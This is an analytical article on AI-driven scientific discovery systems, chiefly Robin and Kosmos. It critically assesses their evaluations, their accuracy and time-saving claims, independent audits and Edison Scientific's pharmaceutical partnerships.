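In May 2026, Rodriques and colleagues added two new results to their announcement. One was validation in primary human RPE cells, which come from human tissue and are usually a better guide to the body than a long-established cell line. The other was KL001, an experimental drug that affects the cells' circadian rhythm. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) reported that nobody had used KL001 in humans or proposed it for AMD, and that the mechanism also appeared to be new.

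KL001 was already on the 2025 list of drugs, but the preprint did not discuss its effect. KL001 is better evidence of originality than ripasudil because it does not follow from the earlier work on ROCK. However, it is much further from use as a treatment because it has no safety record in people.

FutureHouse did not report testing these drugs in animals or patients when the paper came out. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the paper's press release, says the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The experiments measured what cells in a dish did over a few hours, while dry AMD develops over years.

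*Nature* published a paper on Google's Co-Scientist on the same day. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system whose agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses in a similar tournament. The system suggested the compound KIRA6 for acute myeloid leukaemia. In laboratory tests, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.

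### Letting machines run the experiments

According to Clinical Laboratory International, the Robin team estimated that the system cuts the mental work in one cycle of discovery from about 900 human hours to less than two. It does not speed up the laboratory work. The RPE cells alone needed a week to mature after filling the wells.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review of the field, Zitnik (2026) argues that biology differs from mathematics mainly in how answers are checked. A computer can check a mathematical answer almost for free, while each test in biology is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". This fits Robin, which went through two rounds on one disease. Robin also listed drugs for ten other diseases, but the 2025 study did not test them.

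Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has automated much more of the physical work. After Adam, King built a second robot scientist, Eve, which combined automated drug screening with machine learning that chose the next experiments (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues connected Eve's robots to language models and used them to study baker's yeast.

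Their system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns and combined these with measurements of amino acids to produce 1,933 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that raising the level of an amino acid in the cells would increase or decrease their resistance to a toxic substance. GPT-4o designed an experiment for each selected hypothesis and turned the plan into instructions for machines. Robots then mixed the liquids, grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared samples for chemical analysis. People made the stock solutions, checked the plans for safety and occasionally moved a plate or transferred files.

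Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine hypotheses, one of them with existing data. The yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction in three cases. Only one of these, in which arginine made caffeine more harmful to the yeast, also showed the predicted buildup of the amino acid in the cells. Another of the three came from the system's own earlier data. After an experiment with formic acid contradicted the prediction, the system used the results to pick a different compound, aminoadipate, which partly protected the yeast.

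Eve therefore went from a failed prediction to a successful new experiment with very little manual work. But its hypotheses were much simpler than Robin's, and Eve could use only compounds the laboratory had in stock. Brunnsåker and colleagues wrote that the process was still "not fully automated". In September 2026, King and a colleague told Wik (2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*) that for now such systems would augment scientists rather than replace them.

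Robots can also handle the kind of cell that Robin's experiments needed. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2022 system that cultured RPE cells for long periods without contamination while it searched for the best way to produce them. However, that system worked on one procedure, whereas Robin may propose a different assay for every disease. A laboratory would have to set up its robots again for each new assay, and it is often easier to have a person do the work when testing ten drugs.

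## Kosmos: long runs judged by scientists, and use by drug companies

FutureHouse's next system, Kosmos, came out in November 2025. It looks for discoveries in data that scientists have already collected, so it avoids the slow work of wet-lab experiments. It is also far less specialised than Robin, which only looked for drugs. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) used it on subjects from ageing brains to solar cells.

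### How Kosmos works

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for long enough loses track of its findings. In the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) described this as the main limit on systems like Robin. Kosmos addresses this limit with a world model, a structured record of findings that all its agents share and the system keeps updating.

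A scientist starts a run by supplying a research objective and a dataset. Kosmos then works in cycles of up to ten tasks, divided between an agent that searches the literature and one that analyses the data in a code notebook. It adds a summary of each result to the world model, then uses that model to choose the next tasks. For example, if an analysis shows that a gene is less active in old neurons, the next cycle might include a search for what the gene does and a check on whether related genes change too. After up to 12 hours, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a notebook.

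An average run includes 36 literature trajectories, which cover about 1,500 papers, and 166 analysis trajectories, which execute about 42,000 lines of code. That is almost ten times as much code as Robin wrote.

Kosmos revises its hypotheses when existing data contradict them. But it can't change one thing in a living cell to see what effect that has, which is usually how biologists tell a cause from a correlation.

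The first version could also handle only about 5 gigabytes of data, while the studies in BixBench3 average 67. It did poorly with images and raw sequencing files, and it could not fetch public datasets to check its results. Users could not step in during a run. Runs on the same objective could reach different discoveries, and the wording of the objective affected what Kosmos investigated.

### How accurate were the reports?

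Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The evaluators could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to redo the analyses and search the literature themselves. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow:

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
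| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis matters most for discovery. "This gene is less active in old neurons" is a result, while "losing this gene's activity makes the neurons vulnerable" is the sort of claim a scientist would publish as a discovery. Kosmos's 79.4% accuracy figure covers statements of every kind, and most of them were not conclusions. Rodriques and Hinks therefore gave too favourable a picture when they called them all "conclusions".

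The figure for synthesis is also uncertain because it rests on only 19 statements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The evaluators were told to assume the report's context was correct and to judge whether each inference was reasonable, not whether the statement was true, so a reasonable inference from a faulty analysis would have passed.

One that failed was about fats in the brains of cooled mice. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that stayed warm. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation to cold. The evaluator objected that the change might be too small to matter and that untreated mice fell between the two groups. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly at synthesis because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

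They called the evaluators independent, but their list of contributions credits ten of the paper's authors, including Hinks, who works for Edison Scientific, with evaluating Kosmos's output. The list does not show who rated these 102 statements.

Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims. If 79.4% of claims are accurate, about five of the 25 will be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues wrote that no automated method can reliably find the wrong ones. A scientist can follow a claim's citation to the notebook behind it, but checking still takes an expert a lot of time.

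### Six months of work in a day

Edison Scientific's best-known claim about Kosmos is that one run does about six months of a scientist's work. Rodriques and Hinks wrote that the number shocked them and they were very skeptical at first, but they defended it with two other estimates.

One of these counts tasks. It assumes that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one analysis:

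1,500 papers × 0.25 hours + 166 analyses × 2 hours = 375 + 332 = 707 hours

At 174 working hours a month, this is about 4.1 months. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts all the work Kosmos did, whether or not it was worth doing. A specialist would not read 1,500 papers to answer one question. An analysis that produces nothing useful also counts as two hours, and Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes".

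The six-month figure comes from a survey of seven collaborating scientists, who estimated how long their laboratories would have needed to produce similar findings without AI. The average was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Useless analyses don't raise the estimate, because the question was about findings. But the scientists had already seen the answers, which makes it hard to judge how long they would have taken to find them. They were also asked for calendar time, and separately for the number of people who would work on the project full-time, so the six months may include much less than six months of work.

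The remaining estimate comes from three findings that scientists had made before Kosmos reproduced them. Each finding originally took about four months. Rodriques and Hinks consider this estimate more objective than the survey, but acknowledge that nobody knows how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding.

None of these methods subtracts the time people need to prepare the data and check the reports, and evidence like this doesn't support a figure as precise as "six months". The true saving could still be large, and even a few weeks of work saved would be a good return on a run that cost $200 at launch.

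The scientists also rated shorter runs, without knowing how long each run was. Their estimates of how much work a run had done roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20. Rodriques and Hinks describe this as a linear increase, but by this measure each of the last 15 cycles added only about a third as much as each of the first five. They expect that much longer runs might become less valuable, because Kosmos would follow more false leads.

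Rodriques and Hinks compared Kosmos with results from METR, a research group that measures how long a task an AI system can complete. They put METR's estimate for GPT-5 at roughly four hours, and argued that such measurements are probably too simple if Kosmos can do months of work. But the task count gets to months by adding up many short tasks, none longer than a two-hour analysis. A person who reads 1,500 papers has also done months of work, without any single task taking longer than 15 minutes. The advance in Kosmos is that its world model keeps all these tasks directed at one objective.

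### A reproduced finding and a new one

Mitchener and colleagues reported seven discoveries, three of which reproduced work people had already done. The most convincing of the three is about brain cooling. Researchers had activated neurons that lower body temperature in mice. The mice that cooled had smaller brain injuries, but those kept warm during the activation did not benefit. Kosmos received chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice and had to work out which changes in metabolism might explain the protection.

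Kosmos found the biggest change in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Levels of their raw materials had fallen and levels of finished nucleotides had risen, which suggested that the cooled brains were saving energy by recycling old parts. The researchers had reached the same conclusion in a manuscript posted only after the run, so Kosmos could not have read the answer there.

The team checked the result against that manuscript. Nine of Kosmos's top 15 chemicals were also in the researchers' top 15, and the sizes of the changes matched almost perfectly. The match in sizes is weaker evidence of scientific reasoning than the shared explanation, because both analyses calculated averages from the same measurements. Kosmos went too far when it concluded that the brains were not making more nucleotides from scratch. Ruling this out would have required measuring rates, and the data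 only recorded amounts at a single moment.

Of Kosmos's new findings, Mitchener and colleagues most emphasize one about the entorhinal cortex, where the protein tau first builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos had to explain why neurons there are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere, using data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. It identified a gene, Atp10a, that was more active in the vulnerable neurons but became less active with age. The gene encodes a flippase, an enzyme that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane.

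Kosmos then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss. They did not, and nine had also declined. Kosmos proposed that without enough flippases, a fat called phosphatidylserine reaches the outside of the neuron. There it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos also found that genes for engulfing cells were more active in the microglia of old mice.

To check this claim, the team had Edison Scientific's own data analysis agent test it five times on each of three datasets. All five runs on the original data supported the claim, as did all five on another group's mouse data, though the changes there were smaller. Four of the five runs on data from people with Alzheimer's disease supported it. In the human data, flippase activity fell in the entorhinal cortex at about the stage when tau appears there, but not in a region that the disease reaches later.

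These checks make it likely that the drop in gene activity is real. They are much weaker evidence for the explanation, because all three datasets measure gene activity and none shows phosphatidylserine on the surface of a neuron or microglia eating a neuron. Rodriques and Hinks wrote in November 2025 that laboratory tests of this finding and others were under way.

People shaped these runs more than the paper's subtitle, *An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery*, suggests. For a finding on type 2 diabetes, the objective included ranking genetic variants and listed the main criteria used in Kosmos's ranking formula, so Kosmos only had to decide how to combine them. Mitchener and colleagues nevertheless wrote that it devised the formula "without explicit instruction". In another run, on Alzheimer's disease, the team preferred the discoveries from cycle 8 to those from cycle 35. They wrote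 new titles and summaries for the cycle 8 discoveries and had Kosmos produce the final report from them.

### An audit in radiation biology

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) is an audit, from outside the company, of three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. For each hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat calculated how well the genes Kosmos had chosen predicted the outcome, then did the same for thousands of random genes or gene sets. If random genes do about as well, Kosmos has not found anything special.

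One hypothesis was that two genes, CDO1 and OGT, would predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes did at least as well. OGT had a correlation of 0.23, which 34% of random genes matched or beat.

Another was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked patients better than 98% of random gene sets. But 37% of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients by at least as much, so Nusrat and Nusrat called the result plausible but uncertain.

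The last hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would show a stronger response from p53, a protein that helps to prevent cancer. The correlation was slightly negative, and 76% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat called the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" would be fairer because they had only four cell lines. With so few, two unrelated rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed one time in 12. Kosmos was wrong to present so little data as a finding.

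The success with CDO1 is also tentative, because the audit used the same data as Kosmos, and anyone who searches thousands of genes will find a few with strong correlations by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledged that new data or experiments would be a better test. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mixed result fits the company's finding that Kosmos interprets data less reliably than it analyses them.

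Larger tests are hard to design. Edison Scientific calls Kosmos "extremely difficult to benchmark", because each run can take a different route to a different answer.

### Edison Scientific and the new Kosmos

Kosmos and Edison Scientific, the company that sells it, launched on the same day. Rodriques and White wrote that executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about FutureHouse's agents, and that charitable money was the wrong way to pay for sales, payment systems and customer support. Part of the staff moved to Edison, which took over the public platform, while FutureHouse kept its focus on basic research in biology. Rodriques and White were to run both organizations for the time being, with controls to manage conflicts of interest.

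In December 2025 the company raised $70 million from Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and others. In *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, Rodriques and White (2025) said the company aimed to find cures for all diseases by mid-century. They also promised a version of Kosmos that could fetch its own data and that users could steer.

The company released a rebuilt version of Kosmos in May 2026. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) explained in *How We Built Kosmos* that the old version took a single prompt and then worked alone, whatever the question. When someone asked whether it was all right to take two Claritin allergy pills in one day, it used patents and clinical trial results to build a complex model of how the drug moves through the body.

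The new Kosmos is a single agent that works mainly by writing and running code. In earlier systems, engineers made a set of tools for each agent, but by 2026 language models could program well enough to write most of what they needed. Kosmos discusses the approach with its user, takes feedback as it works and can start other agents to explore several hypotheses at once. It still uses a world model, which White and colleagues now describe as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out.

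This removes some of the 2025 limits, especially that users couldn't intervene. It also makes the 2025 evaluation out of date, since the 79.4% accuracy and the six-month estimate describe the old system and the new one may be better or worse. A user who can correct Kosmos halfway through may get a more useful answer, but it is then harder to tell how much of the work Kosmos did.

In July 2026, White, Skarlinski and Hinks reported in *Announcing Edison Advances* that staff had directed Kosmos in building an AI model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents. They called the model state of the art and described the project as an AI scientist "autonomously speeding up one small part of drug discovery". Since people directed the work, "semi-autonomously" would be more accurate.

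### The deals with drug companies

Edison Scientific announced a partnership with the US drug company Incyte on 19 May 2026. Incyte will first use Kosmos to find and check drug targets, and to connect laboratory results with patient data. According to Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery*, Incyte's head of research also saw a chance to help train Kosmos with the company's data. This could be valuable because drug companies have many unpublished failed experiments.

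Rodriques (2026) wrote in *Building AI-Native Biopharma* that Edison Scientific had validated the new Kosmos by reproducing key stages in the development of a cancer drug, up to a mid-stage clinical trial. The announcement gives no scores or criteria for success. The joint press release, Incyte (2026), reports no results either, but says the two companies will measure the effect on decision quality and on the long-term output of new drugs.

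The second deal, in June, was with Population Health Partners, an investment firm whose team built the obesity drug company Metsera. The two plan to start biotechnology companies together. Edison Scientific (2026) announced that work had begun on a drug already in clinical trials, which it said could affect 10% of the world's population. In *Creating Novel Biotechs Focused on Population-Scale Diseases*, Rodriques (2026) added that Kosmos would help write the applications that companies must submit before testing a drug in people. He predicted that this would shorten the path to approval for such tests, but gave no measurements.

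These deals are good evidence that drug companies find Kosmos promising enough to try, but not yet that it produces better drugs. Evidence of that will take years, since Rodriques gives the median time from first human trial to approval as 10.5 years. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in mid-2026 would be approved around the end of 2036, three years after FutureHouse's ten-year goal ends. Earlier signs, such as whether Kosmos picks drug targets that hold up in the laboratory, would be more useful for judging the forecast.

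The move to business customers has also affected academics, which matters for the goal of helping every scientist do 10 or 100 times more. In December 2025 Rodriques and White said that academics would keep getting 650 free credits a month, enough for three Kosmos runs. They set no end date but did not promise to continue forever. Five months later the company replaced the monthly credits with a single grant of 2,000 and said a new free tier would follow.

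### The founders' new timeline

In the announcement that launched the company, Rodriques and White said their ten-year goal now felt "immediately within reach" because agents had beaten people at searching the literature, Robin had found a possible drug, and Kosmos could do months of work in a day. They added that almost everything they had tried had "just worked".

The first two reasons are sound but limited, and the third depends on the survey and task count behind the six-month figure. The founders may still be right, but they also had a commercial interest in optimism, as they were introducing a product and would announce $70 million in new funding six weeks later. An outside catalogue by Scripps AI Enablement also classes Kosmos as "semi-autonomous", because a scientist supplies the objective and the data and the system does the rest.

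Independent researchers are more cautious about going beyond that. Nusrat and Nusrat recommend treating Kosmos as a powerful tool whose results need auditing. Zitnik envisages AI continuously reviewing hypotheses against new results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. In their review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, published on 4 December 2026, Guo, Di and colleagues expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and execution, but think people will remain central to framing problems, judging results critically and taking responsibility for them.
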